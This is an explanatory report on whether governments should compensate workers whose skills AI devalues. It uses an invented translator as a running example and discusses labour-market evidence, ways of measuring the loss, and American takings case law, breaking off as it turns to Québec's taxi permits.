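# Should governments compensate workers whose skills AI makes worthless?

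## What the question asks

Compensation for skill obsolescence is a proposed policy under which a government would pay, or otherwise help, workers whose training has lost its market value. The idea draws on economics, law and political philosophy, and on older disputes over what a state owes the owner of a house in the path of a road, a miner whose pit closes under a climate law, or a taxi owner whose licence loses most of its value when ride-hailing apps arrive. AI has brought the same dispute to skilled office work, and translators faced it early.

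Denise, an invented worker, is 45, lives in Wisconsin and translates contracts and financial filings from Spanish into English. She borrowed money for a master's degree in translation, has nearly paid it back, and spent most of her twenties and thirties learning how two legal systems name the same things. She also interprets at the county courthouse a few days a month. Until recently, she translated agencies' documents from scratch. Now most agencies run the text through an AI system first and pay her about half her old rate per word to correct the result, which is known as post-editing. One long-standing client no longer has a person check the AI's translations.

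Real translators report similar losses. In the Financial Times newsletter *How AI has de-skilled translation*, a subtitler recalled an agency cutting its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it moved to post-editing, and a translator of legal and financial texts said rates in that field had fallen by about half. American translators' share of all employment has dropped almost 20 per cent from its peak, and their typical wage is now consistently below the national average for the first time. Those figures leave out freelancers such as Denise, who have probably fared worse. Part of the decline predates today's AI. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010 and found that wider use of Google Translate went with lower translator employment.

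For *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, Bowker and Rodrigues (2026) surveyed members of the province's professional association in late 2025. Of the 197 who answered the question, 29.4 per cent were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI tools and 52.8 per cent were not. Only 175 of roughly 2,750 members finished the survey, and people who had already quit translating may no longer have been on the mailing list, so the true effect could be larger or smaller.

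### Losing a skill's value and losing a job

Economists call Denise's skills human capital, meaning skills and knowledge that raise a person's earnings and take time or money to acquire. She invested in them early in exchange for income later, as she might have invested in a shop or a machine. But she cannot sell her skills or spread her risk by owning small shares of many professions, and she would struggle to find an insurer for them.

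Skill obsolescence is the loss of a skill's market value because someone or something can now do the work more cheaply another way. Denise translates as well as she ever did, but the price of translation has fallen.

How much that hurts depends on where else her abilities would earn money. Some are general skills that employers in many fields would pay for, such as writing clear English, meeting deadlines and handling difficult clients. Others are specific to her occupation, such as knowing which English term a court will accept for a Spanish form of mortgage. If she becomes an office manager, she can still use her general skills, but the specific ones will earn her almost nothing. Most abilities fall between the two, and AI makes them harder to classify, since a system that translates contracts can also draft an office manager's letters.

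Losing a skill's value is different from losing a job. If Denise had worked on the staff of an agency that went bankrupt in 2010, she would have lost her job, but her skill would have kept its value and another agency would have hired her at similar pay. Today she has plenty of work, but her skill is worth about half as much. She is not yet a displaced worker, meaning someone who has permanently lost a job or an occupation because demand for the work has gone, though she may become one.

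*Beyond Job Displacement*, by the economists Autor and Thompson, shows that the loss of a skill's value and the loss of jobs do not always go together. Forty years ago accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did routine work of the kind computers were about to take over. Since then the wages of inventory clerks have fallen 13 per cent while their numbers have grown 175 per cent. Scanners and stock systems took over the tracking and pricing that had needed training, so more people could do the remaining work, and the newcomers held pay down. Software took over accounting clerks' filing and simple arithmetic but left the harder reconciliation work, and their wages rose 39 per cent while their employment fell 32 per cent. Across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018, a fall of one standard deviation in the expertise an occupation required was associated with a wage fall of about 18 per cent.

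These figures are averages for occupations and do not track individuals, so the 39 per cent does not include an accounting clerk whom software pushed out in 1995. Still, they point to two risks for legislators. A scheme that pays only people who lose their jobs would have missed the inventory clerks, whose occupation was growing rapidly, and it would miss Denise. A scheme that pays everyone in an occupation "exposed" to AI would send money to some people whose pay is about to rise.

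Autor and Thompson reject the idea that the supply of new expertise will run out, but they observe that it typically benefits people other than those whose expertise has just become obsolete. This weakens the usual reassurance that displaced workers will move into new kinds of work. The difficulty also depends on age. A translator of 25 has forty years to earn back the cost of retraining, and one of 63 can reasonably stop working. Denise, at 45, has perhaps twenty working years left, which is long enough to need another occupation but rather short to recover the cost of a long course.

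### What relief can consist of

Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, treated questions of this type as "transition policy", which concerns whether, how much and how to soften the effect of a policy change on investments people made before it. Transition relief covers any measure that softens the loss people suffer when rules or conditions change.

- Cash is a lump sum or a run of payments that the recipient can spend on anything.
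- Debt relief cancels some or all of what a person borrowed to acquire the thing that has lost its value.
- Wage insurance is a temporary payment that covers part of the gap when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job.
- Retraining schemes pay for a course, and sometimes for living costs while the student attends it.
- An early pension lets an older worker leave the labour market before the normal retirement age.
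- A phase-in delays a new rule, or brings it in by steps, so that people have time to adjust.
- An exemption for existing holders, often called grandfathering, keeps them under the old rule and applies the new one only to newcomers.

Each of these policies would help different people. Debt relief would do little for Denise, who has almost cleared her loan, but a great deal for a 26-year-old graduate who has barely begun to repay. Wage insurance in its usual form would not cover her, because she has not taken a new job but earns less in the same occupation. Phase-ins and exemptions require a rule whose timing the government controls, and no legislature decided when her agencies switched to AI.

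### Three grounds for paying

People who say that the government "owes" Denise something may mean one of three things, and each leads to a different cheque.

They may mean that she has a legal right to compensation. A constitution, statute or contract may oblige the state to pay even if the legislature thinks it unwise. The best-known example is a taking, in which the government acquires private property, or restricts it so severely that the constitution requires compensation. Anyone who can prove ownership can claim, rich or poor, and in the United States the amount is ordinarily the market value of what the government took. A translator whose skill does not count as property gets nothing on this ground, however large her loss.

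They may mean compensation, which aims to put a person back roughly where she would have been without the loss. It goes to everyone who suffered the loss and grows with its size. A patent translator who used to earn twice as much as Denise would therefore receive about twice as much, even if she were wealthy.

Compensation for a wrong also requires a wrongdoer, who would normally pay it. Many translators think AI developers have wronged them. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) argues that translators have long been teaching AI, largely through translation memories, databases that store each source sentence beside its human translation. Agencies adopted these databases as productivity tools, but they also turned translators' judgements into machine-readable training material. In a British survey by the Society of Authors, reported in The Next Web's *4 in 10 translators are losing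 work to AI* (2024), translators wanted payment from AI developers, and 36 per cent had already lost work to generative AI.

The argument has force, but it supports a smaller claim than translators may hope for. If the wrong was using Denise's sentences without permission, the natural compensation is what a licence for them would have cost. Her income would have fallen just as far without her sentences, because the developers had millions of others. A colleague who kept every file off shared databases has suffered the same loss and has no such claim.

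Or they may mean that Denise needs help. Help based on need depends on a person's current situation, not on how she got there. The amount is the gap between her means, including savings and a spouse's salary, and some acceptable standard of living. Denise would therefore get nothing if she were married to a well-paid engineer, while a cook who never paid for any training and whose restaurant closed for reasons unrelated to AI might get a lot.

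Confusing compensation for loss with relief of need leads to badly drafted laws. A legislator who defends a scheme as compensation but excludes anyone with savings is applying a test of need, and will find it hard to explain to the excluded workers why their loss does not count. If a scheme is meant to relieve hardship but pays for lost earnings, the largest sums go to the people who earned the most.

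### Losses from rules and losses from machines

People can suffer losses because a government changes a rule, such as by abolishing a licence they have paid for, or because a competitor in the market offers something better or cheaper. Kaplow noted that American governments often gave relief after tax reform, deregulation and takings, but gave none to people hurt as judges slowly changed liability rules. He also argued that the source of a loss should matter much less than most people suppose. His argument rests on how people behave when they expect compensation.

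AI affects skills mostly through the market. No law ever reserved commercial translation for people like Denise, and her agencies needed nobody's permission to change their methods. Even where a profession has some legal standing, the law may protect only its title. Translators in Quebec can qualify for the reserved title "certified translator", as Bowker and Rodrigues note, but clients can still buy translations from someone without the title or from a machine.

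Medicine is different because the law reserves many tasks for licence-holders, and an AI system cannot lawfully do them until the state allows it. Utah has begun to allow this through agreements that set a rule aside for one company for a limited period, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Under the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the company's AI may authorise renewals of prescriptions that a clinician has already written, and the state's licensing division "will forgo any enforcement action for unlawful conduct" over that use. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the state approved an AI that writes initial prescriptions for acne, with physicians overseeing it.

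Utah's doctors have lost very little so far. The pilots run for at most twelve months at a time, with up to two extensions, a licensed physician's name still goes on every prescription, and Doctronic's own proposal describes renewals as a chore that contributes to burnout. Losing control of diagnosis would matter more. Autor and Thompson expect that doctors' wages may fall if AI weakens that control, and that nurses and physician assistants could gain if the law lets them take on more. AI and the rule change would then both be causes of the doctors' loss, since either one alone would cost them little or nothing.

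The same thing nearly happened to Denise's courthouse work. In May 2025, senators in her state introduced the Wisconsin Legislature's *Senate Bill 295* (2025), which would have let a court use AI translation "in lieu of or in addition to an interpreter" in any civil proceeding. The bill failed in March 2026. If it had passed and the county had stopped calling her, she could have blamed a statute for the loss of her court work, but only her clients for the rest of her loss.

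Governments also buy translation, which makes it harder to separate the losses they cause from those the market causes. In July 2025 the US Justice Department encouraged federal agencies to consider offering some services only in English and to use AI and machine translation to save money, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*. An agency that replaces its translators with software is acting much as a private customer would. But the guidance also carried out an executive order that, according to Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* (2025), rolled back a decades-old policy requiring agencies to improve access for people with limited English. That policy had created some of the demand for translation, so a translator who trained to meet it has a better case for calling the loss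 government-caused than one who lost a corporate client.

### The order of the decision

A legislator deciding whether to pay Denise first has to establish how much she has lost, because without a figure nobody can tell whether a scheme would cost millions or hundreds of billions. The legislator then has to establish whether the law already requires payment. If it does, the legislature can argue only about the amount and the method. Otherwise, payment is a policy choice that needs justification.

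The next question is how a promise of payment would change people's choices. Students might keep training for disappearing work because of it. This is a form of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk, or do less to avoid a loss, when someone else will bear it. The question after that is whether payment would be fair, both to Denise and to the cook, whose taxes may help to pay her. Earlier cases in which governments paid or refused can test the answers to both questions. After that, it is worth designing a scheme and deciding who qualifies, for how much, and in what form.

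All of this assumes a labour market in which some skills lose their value while others keep it. Autor and Thompson were highly confident that most adults in 2030 would still work in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but they were less certain about 2040 and 2050, and Denise will not turn 65 until 2046. If machines came to do nearly all work more cheaply than people, there would be no reason to compensate translators in particular. Autor and Thompson suggest preparing for that possibility by giving everyone a stake in productive assets from birth.

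The last question is who pays. Taxpayers are the default, but a legislature could instead charge those who gained from the change that halved Denise's rate, including the companies that sell the software and the clients who now buy translation more cheaply.

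## Measuring the lost value of a skill

Denise earned $70,000 a year before her agencies switched to post-editing, and she now earns $45,000. Her rate per word halved, but her income fell by less because correcting a draft takes less time than translating from scratch and the courthouse still pays her the same. She expects to work for another twenty years. Her loss comes to about $31,000, $45,000 or $372,000, depending on what a legislator counts.

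### Three figures for one translator

The largest figure is her lost earnings, meaning the difference between what she would have earned and what she will earn, added up until she retires. Twenty years at $25,000 makes $500,000. But money paid today is worth more than the same sum in 2046, because she could invest it. Economists therefore discount future losses, dividing each one by one plus an interest rate for every year until it arrives. In symbols,

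loss = Σ (Wₜ − Aₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

where Wₜ is the pay she would have received in year t, Aₜ is the pay she does receive, r is the discount rate and the sum runs over her twenty remaining years. At a rate of 3 per cent above inflation, the first year's $25,000 counts as $24,272 and the last year's as $13,842, and the total is about $372,000. If the government paid her that sum now and she invested it at 3 per cent, she could draw the missing $25,000 every year until she is 65.

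If the payment is meant to compensate workers, lost earnings are the right measure. They also come closest to a market price. Nobody can buy Denise's skill, but the buyer of a shop pays for the income it will bring, so a court that treated her skill as property would probably award a sum close to her lost earnings.

Unrecovered cost is the part of her spending on training that she has not yet had time to earn back. Suppose her master's degree cost $90,000 when she was 25, counting fees and the pay she gave up while studying, and she expected to use it for forty years. Spread evenly, the cost is $2,250 a year. She has used the degree for twenty years, so $45,000 is unrecovered. The owner of a power station could make the same calculation for a stranded asset, an investment that loses its value before the end of its expected life because policy or technology has changed.

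Spreading the cost of her training evenly over the years is only a convention. If she had to earn back the cost with 3 per cent interest, as a borrower repays a mortgage, about $58,000 would remain to be recovered. Her training has also kept some of its value. If she could earn $40,000 in a job that needs no special training, her skill used to add $30,000 a year and now adds $5,000. It has lost five-sixths of its value, so her claim under the even spread would shrink from $45,000 to $37,500.

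This measure suits people who think the state should refund what Denise spent in good faith but should not guarantee her the return she hoped for. This narrower compensation leaves her roughly where she would be if she had never trained. It leaves out most of what she knows about the two legal systems, because she learned that on the job in her twenties and thirties and has no receipts for it.

If compensation is based on need, the relevant figure is the income she lacks while she finds new work, not her old salary or tuition fees. Suppose her household needs $3,500 a month and the courthouse brings in $900. The gap is $2,600 a month, or $31,200 for a year of retraining and job-hunting, and each additional six months adds $15,600.

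The length of that search depends partly on how many other people are searching. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) simulates a retraining system with a limited number of places. When the main phase of AI adoption took 4.4 years instead of 14.6, the share of displaced workers who lastingly left the labour force rose from 8 to 26 per cent, even though the same number of people lost their jobs. Nobody has observed such a queue for retraining places among workers displaced by AI, but a budget for income support that assumes a normal search time could fall well short if many occupations shrink at once.

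### How far the largest figure moves

Lost earnings depend on guesses about the next twenty years, and reasonable people can guess differently. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Denise's lost earnings |
|---|---|
| $70,000 against $45,000 for 20 years, discounted at 3% | $372,000 |
| Discount rate of 1% | $451,000 |
| Discount rate of 7% | $265,000 |
| Without AI, her pay would have risen 1% a year | $477,000 |
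| Without AI, her pay would have fallen 2% a year | $195,000 |
| She moves to another job that pays $55,000 | $223,000 |
| The scheme measures from a year when her pay had already slipped to $55,000 | $149,000 |

A low discount rate suits a certain loss, but a higher one makes sense if the translator might have lost the income anyway, through illness or a shrinking market. The market for translators was already shrinking before today's AI, so the row with pay falling 2 per cent a year is plausible. On that assumption, she would have lost almost half of the $372,000 even without AI.

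Her new pay is uncertain too. Clients may stop paying for post-editing, or the remaining work may become harder and better paid. Autor and Thompson describe such a reversal in warehouses, where stock systems first removed the skilled parts of the job and robots may now make the jobs that are left more technical. A lump sum fixed in 2026 could turn out far too small or far too large, whereas annual payments could follow her actual income.

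### What displaced workers have lost

*Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993), the study that later work builds on, suggests that twenty years of lower pay is plausible, even though most people who lose a job find another. It used Pennsylvania's quarterly earnings records from 1974 to 1986 to compare the pay of 6,435 displaced workers with that of people who kept their jobs throughout. Each displaced worker had spent at least six years with a firm that had shrunk by 30 per cent or more, and left it between 1980 and 1986.

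The estimated loss was much larger when displaced workers were compared with those who kept their jobs. Workers who left in late 1981 had averaged $21,868 a year in 1974–79, in 1987 dollars, and earned $19,759 in 1986, a drop of about $2,100. Over the same period, the pay of those who kept their jobs rose by $3,095. The displaced workers were therefore earning $5,203 a year less than they could have expected had they stayed.

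Across the whole sample, the shortfall was about 40 per cent of earlier earnings in the first year and still about 25 per cent in the fifth, with little sign of recovery after the third. Pay had begun to fall about three years before people left, so a scheme that measures losses against their last year's pay would understate them. Jacobson and colleagues put the average loss up to retirement at roughly $80,000, and time out of work could explain at most a quarter of it. Income support during the job search would not have covered the rest.

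These were long-serving workers, who made up only about 18 per cent of displaced workers nationally, and many lost their jobs in a deep recession. In the fifth year, losses were 34 per cent for people displaced in Pittsburgh in 1982 and 19 per cent for those displaced in Philadelphia in 1985. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited*, a study of mass layoffs in Connecticut, found losses of more than 30 per cent at first and as much as 15 per cent six years later. If Denise's gap stayed at $25,000 for six years and then narrowed to 15 per cent of her old pay, she would lose about $235,000 in earnings.

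Comparing laid-off workers who stay in their industry with those who leave helps show how much of the loss in pay comes from lost skill. Among manufacturing workers in Pennsylvania, the earnings of those who found a job in the same narrow industry were down 17 per cent after five years, while the earnings of those who left manufacturing were down 38 per cent. In Derek Neal's 1995 study of industry-specific human capital, based on the federal Displaced Worker Surveys, people who changed industry after a layoff also lost more pay than similar people who stayed. Among those who changed, the loss was larger for people with more experience and longer service. Some of what they knew was valuable throughout their old industry but not outside it, like Denise's knowledge of mortgage terms.

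But the 17 per cent is also a reason for caution, because people who went back to the same kind of work still lost a good deal of pay. Their old employer may have paid above the going rate, or a union may have won them higher wages. A scheme that reimburses the whole fall in pay after a layoff would cover the loss of these advantages as well as the lost value of a skill.

Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, estimate that technological change accounts for 45 per cent of the fall in earnings after job loss. They used the skill requirements in nearly all online job advertisements to estimate how fast technology was changing each occupation. Employers were still advertising jobs in the old occupation, but the new jobs required skills that the laid-off workers lacked, so the workers moved to lower-paying occupations where they could use the skills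 they had. The 45 per cent is an average, so an official cannot use it to determine how much of one person's loss came from technology. It also describes people who had already lost a job, and Denise has not lost hers.

### Jobs and pay since 2022

By late 2026 mass displacement had not appeared in the American labour market. The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. Employment at those firms rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. It rose by about 4 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, roughly those where a language model could speed up the largest share of tasks.

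Young workers have fared much worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. This left employment in the exposed group 19 per cent below where it would have been had it kept pace. Workers in their late thirties and older showed no comparable gap. The gap came from hiring, since young people in exposed jobs were no more likely to leave or lose them than before. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in those where people mostly use it to help with tasks.

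Base pay has not diverged in the same way. This is consistent with Denise's experience, because the ADP sample covers full-time employees, and an agency can halve a freelancer's rate much more easily than a firm can halve a salary.

For experienced workers, the trouble tends to start after a job ends. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022 because people take longer to find new work, not because they lose their jobs faster. *Aggregate or Structural* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) found that the chance of finding a job fell most among people with stable work histories in highly exposed occupations. But that group is too small to explain the national slowdown, and less exposed workers account for about half of it.

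Other studies find smaller effects. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, whether they compared them with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The result held when they also counted graduates who had stopped looking but said they wanted a job. This may be compatible with the payroll evidence, because a graduate who gives up on programming and takes a job in a shop counts as employed.

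*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report with the largest estimate in circulation, that the country would have 1.5 million more white-collar jobs if growth had followed its pre-pandemic path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report lists higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic over-hiring as possible causes alongside AI. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects the "low-hire, low-fire" job market to last another year.

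### Separating AI from other causes

ChatGPT appeared in the same year that the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates. Technology firms had just hired heavily during the pandemic, and the spread of remote work had made it easier to move office jobs abroad. Any of these other changes could have reduced junior hiring even without AI.

Researchers try to separate them by comparing occupations that differ in their exposure to AI but are otherwise similar. In the payroll data, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 18 percentage points further in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. Adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates left that gap almost unchanged. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen suggest in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that this is because the jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend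 to be those that AI affects least. Adjusting for remote work cut the gap only to about 15 points. This adjustment also helps account for offshoring, because a job done from home can often be done from another country. The gap also persisted when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out technology firms, which were the most notorious for over-hiring.

Education made more difference. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halved the gap to about 9 points, and adjusting for interest rates, education and remote work together left a gap of 8 points, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. AI is best at the kind of knowledge that people learn from courses and textbooks, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's own effect. Alternatively, graduates' jobs may be doing badly for a reason unrelated to AI.

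The timing of the decline also complicates measurement. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared young workers within the same firm and month, to exclude shocks that hit the whole firm, the decline became clear only in 2024. They accept that something other than AI probably caused at least part of the earlier fall. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the decline among workers aged 22 to 24 to monetary policy.

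Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, applied the same classification of exposed industries to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and their aftermaths. Young workers in those industries fell behind by about as much then, before generative AI existed, as they have recently. But employment of older workers in the same industries also shrank in the earlier episodes, while this time it has roughly held steady.

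Evidence from firms that adopt AI is mixed. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), a research review, cites a study in which American firms that adopted AI hired fewer juniors. In Denmark, however, young workers' employment fell no more in workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI than in others.

Studies that find no effect on jobs deserve the same scrutiny. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, note that between late 2024 and mid-2026 American workers spent 4.1 to 6.3 per cent of their hours using generative AI and reported saving 1.4 to 2.2 per cent. Even if employers had turned every saved hour into fewer jobs, they find, the effect would have fallen within the margin of error of the two national survey comparisons they re-estimated. "No detectable effect" in these comparisons is therefore compatible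 with anything from no displacement to as much as the reported time savings would allow.

AI probably explains part of the fall in junior hiring, but researchers cannot yet measure how much. Even a precise estimate would describe groups of thousands. If officials knew that AI had caused half of a national shortfall, they still could not tell whether it had removed the job a particular applicant would have had. This is a serious difficulty for any scheme that bases eligibility on AI being the cause.

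### Where the measurements go wrong

One simple approach is to count the layoffs that employers attribute to AI. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, reports a Goldman Sachs count of about 1,200 such layoffs in October 2026 and 208,000 since May 2023. By comparison, 1.5 million American workers lost their jobs to plant closures and permanent layoffs in 1988, a good year for employment. The AI count could be too high, because blaming AI sounds better to investors than admitting weak sales or careless hiring. It could also be too low, because naming AI may alarm the remaining staff.

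Layoff counts leave out employers' decisions to pause hiring. According to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026), a staffing firm told the Boston Fed that some larger companies had laid people off for reasons unrelated to AI. An IT services firm, which had laid nobody off, said it had paused hiring while it considered using AI instead.

Layoff counts also miss people whose jobs survive. Denise has never been laid off, and a household survey would count her as employed. In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues compared the text of patents with descriptions of job tasks, then followed individual workers' earnings in American administrative data. Technologies that replaced labour lowered the earnings of workers of every kind. Technologies that made labour more productive raised employment and total wages in an occupation, but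 older and highly paid workers already in it tended to lose earnings, so statistics for the whole occupation can hide their losses. The Pennsylvania researchers found smaller losses among people who kept their jobs in failing firms, about a fifth of what those who left lost.

The hardest case is somebody who never got a first job. Suppose a 25-year-old has just finished the same master's degree as Denise and cannot find work as a translator. She has no previous salary from which to measure a loss. If an official assumed that she would have earned $70,000 a year for forty years and will now earn $45,000, her lost earnings would be about $578,000, more than Denise's, even though she never worked as a translator. Her unrecovered cost is easier to establish. It is the full $90,000, because she has used none of her training. If she has no savings, she may also need more support than Denise while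 she looks for work. The payroll data suggest that many people are in her position, but employers who cancel vacancies have no record of who would have filled them.

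## Whether the law already requires payment

No statute entitles Denise to payment for the lost value of her skill, so a legal claim would have to rest on the constitution. The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The Supreme Court has held the states to the same rule since 1897, and Wisconsin's constitution has a similar clause.

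These clauses bind only governments, so Denise's agencies took nothing from her in the constitutional sense, and the state does not owe her money for failing to stop them. If Wisconsin's failed bill on AI interpreting had become law, she could at most have claimed compensation for the $900 a month she earns at the courthouse.

### How a court decides

A court first asks whether the claimant owned property. The Constitution protects property without defining it, so judges look mainly to state law. Property need not be physical. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court treated a pesticide maker's secret test data as property because Missouri law did. If Wisconsin seized Denise's glossaries and translation files to build a public translation system, she would have a fair claim to compensation for the files.

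The court then asks whether the government took the property. If officials seize or occupy it, they almost always have to pay, however small the loss. A rule that leaves the owner in possession is harder to classify. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a developer had paid $975,000 for two beach lots shortly before the state banned building on them. The Court held that a rule removing all economic value from land is a taking, unless older law already barred the use. But it added that owners of goods, unlike owners of land, should expect that new rules might make their property worthless. This matters for workers because a skill is more like goods than land.

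When a rule removes only part of a property's value, courts apply the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The railway company that owned Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower above it, and the city refused because the station was a landmark. The Supreme Court sided with the city after weighing three factors: the economic impact on the owner, the owner's "distinct investment-backed expectations", and the character of the government's action.

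The economic impact on Denise depends on what a court measures her loss against. Her pay has fallen 36 per cent, but the part that comes from her training has fallen by five-sixths. Courts tend to use the larger base. In *Murr v. Wisconsin* (2017), a family could not sell one of two adjoining riverside lots separately, and the Supreme Court judged their loss against the value of both lots together. Even a very large loss may not be enough to require compensation. In 1915 the Court upheld a Los Angeles ban on brickmaking in one district, although a brickmaker there said the ban had cut his land's value from $800,000 to $60,000.

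To satisfy the expectations factor, owners must show they invested in reasonable reliance on the rules not changing. Monsanto's claim survived only for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when a statute guaranteed confidentiality. Denise spent $90,000 on her degree, but no statute guaranteed her a market for translation.

The character of the government's action also counts against her. Judges are most sympathetic when the government physically invades property and least sympathetic when it adjusts "the benefits and burdens of economic life" for everybody. A law that lets AI into a market is an adjustment of this sort.

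If there has been a taking, the court orders the government to pay the market value of what it took on the day of the taking, based on what the owner lost, not what the government gained. For Denise that would point to her $372,000 in lost earnings, but courts have been reluctant to pay for lost earnings even when the government plainly took something. In *Mitchell v. United States* (1925), the army had acquired a family's farmland in Maryland for a weapons proving ground. The family grew and canned a special grade of corn, and they lost their business because they could find no other suitable land. The Supreme Court held that the government owed them for the land but not for the business.

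### Why a skill has not counted as property

Denise's larger difficulty is property, and the cases against her go back almost two centuries. In 1785 Massachusetts chartered a company to build a toll bridge across the Charles River between Boston and Charlestown. The bridge was very profitable. In 1828 the state chartered a second bridge nearby, which was to become free once its builders had recovered their costs, and the first company's toll revenue collapsed. The company sued, mainly on the ground that the state had broken its contract, because the takings clause did not yet apply to the states.

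In *Charles River Bridge v. Warren Bridge* (1837), a bridge company lost its case against a rival that the state had licensed. Chief Justice Taney held that the company's charter gave it the right to run a bridge and collect tolls. The charter did not mention a right to be the only bridge, and the Court would not infer one. Taney warned that otherwise the old turnpike companies could demand payment from every railway that had taken their traffic. Justice Story argued in dissent that nobody would invest in public works if the state could destroy the investment by licensing a competitor.

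The Supreme Court later applied similar reasoning to businesses and earnings. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), traders could no longer sell objects made with eagle feathers, including those they had owned before the ban. The Court found no taking and called the loss of future profits "a slender reed" for such a claim. In *College Savings Bank v. Florida Prepaid* (1999), it said that a firm's assets are property, including its goodwill (the value of its reputation and customers), but that the activity of doing business or making a profit is not.

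The law can treat a job as property for the limited purpose of requiring a fair hearing before dismissal. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a Wisconsin state university told a teacher hired for one year that it would not renew his contract. The Supreme Court held that he had no property in the post because nothing entitled him to keep it. Tenured teachers do have such an entitlement, so the university must give them a hearing before it dismisses them, but this does not require the state to compensate them if their subject disappears.

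Divorce courts have come closest to ruling on whether training is property. In the 1978 Colorado case *In re Marriage of Graham*, a woman who had worked full-time as an airline stewardess while her husband earned a business degree asked for a share of the degree's value. The state's supreme court held that a degree is not property, because the holder cannot sell it, give it away or leave it to an heir. New York's highest court reached the opposite conclusion in 1985 and divided the value of a doctor's medical licence, but the legislature abolished that rule thirty years later. The Colorado court's reasoning would also defeat Denise's claim, since nobody else can own her skill.

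European law is more generous on this point. In *Van Marle v. Netherlands* (1986), the Dutch authorities had refused to register four accountants who had practised for years before a new law restricted the title. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the clientele they had built up by their own work was a possession, and that losing the title had reduced its value. It still ruled against them, because the Netherlands was entitled to regulate the profession and had made transitional arrangements for people already in practice. Even when a court treats a professional's practice as property, the government may therefore have to justify its rule but not pay compensation.

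### Taxi licences in American courts

A taxi licence looks much more like property than a skill does. In many cities owners could buy, sell, lease and mortgage licences, often called medallions. City governments kept the number low, which pushed up the price, and some sold medallions at auction. If any worker's investment in an occupation qualified for compensation, a taxi licence should have.

Minneapolis began to phase out its limit on taxi licences in 2006, and the existing owners sued. In *Minneapolis Taxi Owners Coalition v. City of Minneapolis* (2009), the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit accepted that an owner might have property in a transferable licence, but held that this property did not include the part of the market price that came from the city limiting the number of licences. The owners kept their licences but lost most of what they had paid for them, because most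 of the price had come from that limit.

Seven years later Judge Richard Posner applied the same distinction to Uber in two opinions for the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Denise's state, Wisconsin. In *Illinois Transportation Trade Association v. City of Chicago* (2016), medallion owners complained that the city had let ride-hailing companies carry passengers under lighter rules. Posner replied that Chicago had not confiscated any medallions, only exposed their owners to competition. He reasoned that a licence to run a coffee shop does not give its holder the right to stop a tea shop from opening. If established businesses had a right to keep out new ones, he wrote, we might still have the horse and buggy, the telegraph and the slide rule.

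The Milwaukee case, *Joe Sanfelippo Cabs v. City of Milwaukee*, came out the same day. The city had limited the number of taxi permits, which sold for as much as $150,000, but removed the limit after a state judge found it unconstitutional. Posner held that a legal limit on permits is a policy, not a promise to keep it, so the city could remove the limit without compensating permit owners. In 2018, federal appeals courts reached similar results for Newark and Miami-Dade County.

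Some New York taxi owners bought medallions from the city at auctions in 2013 and 2014, just before prices collapsed. They sued under contract law, arguing that the city had broken an implied duty of good faith by allowing ride-hailing apps to compete with them. In *Singh v. City of New York* (2023), the state's Court of Appeals rejected the claim because the buyers had signed forms stating that the city made no promises about the medallions' future value or about future rules. The ruling rejected an implied-contract argument similar to the one the Charles River company made in 1837, but it did not address takings.

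Florida's licence holders had better wording to rely on, because a statute had called their licences "private property", but they still lost *Bojorquez v. State* in June 2025. That wording makes clear that the state cannot simply give a licence to someone else, but it does not settle whether the owner also has a right to a market without new competitors. American courts have consistently refused to infer that right.

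### Québec's taxi permits

A court in Québec did order the government to pay permit holders, and the judgment stood for nearly two years. The case went further than the American ones because the province abolished its permits altogether.

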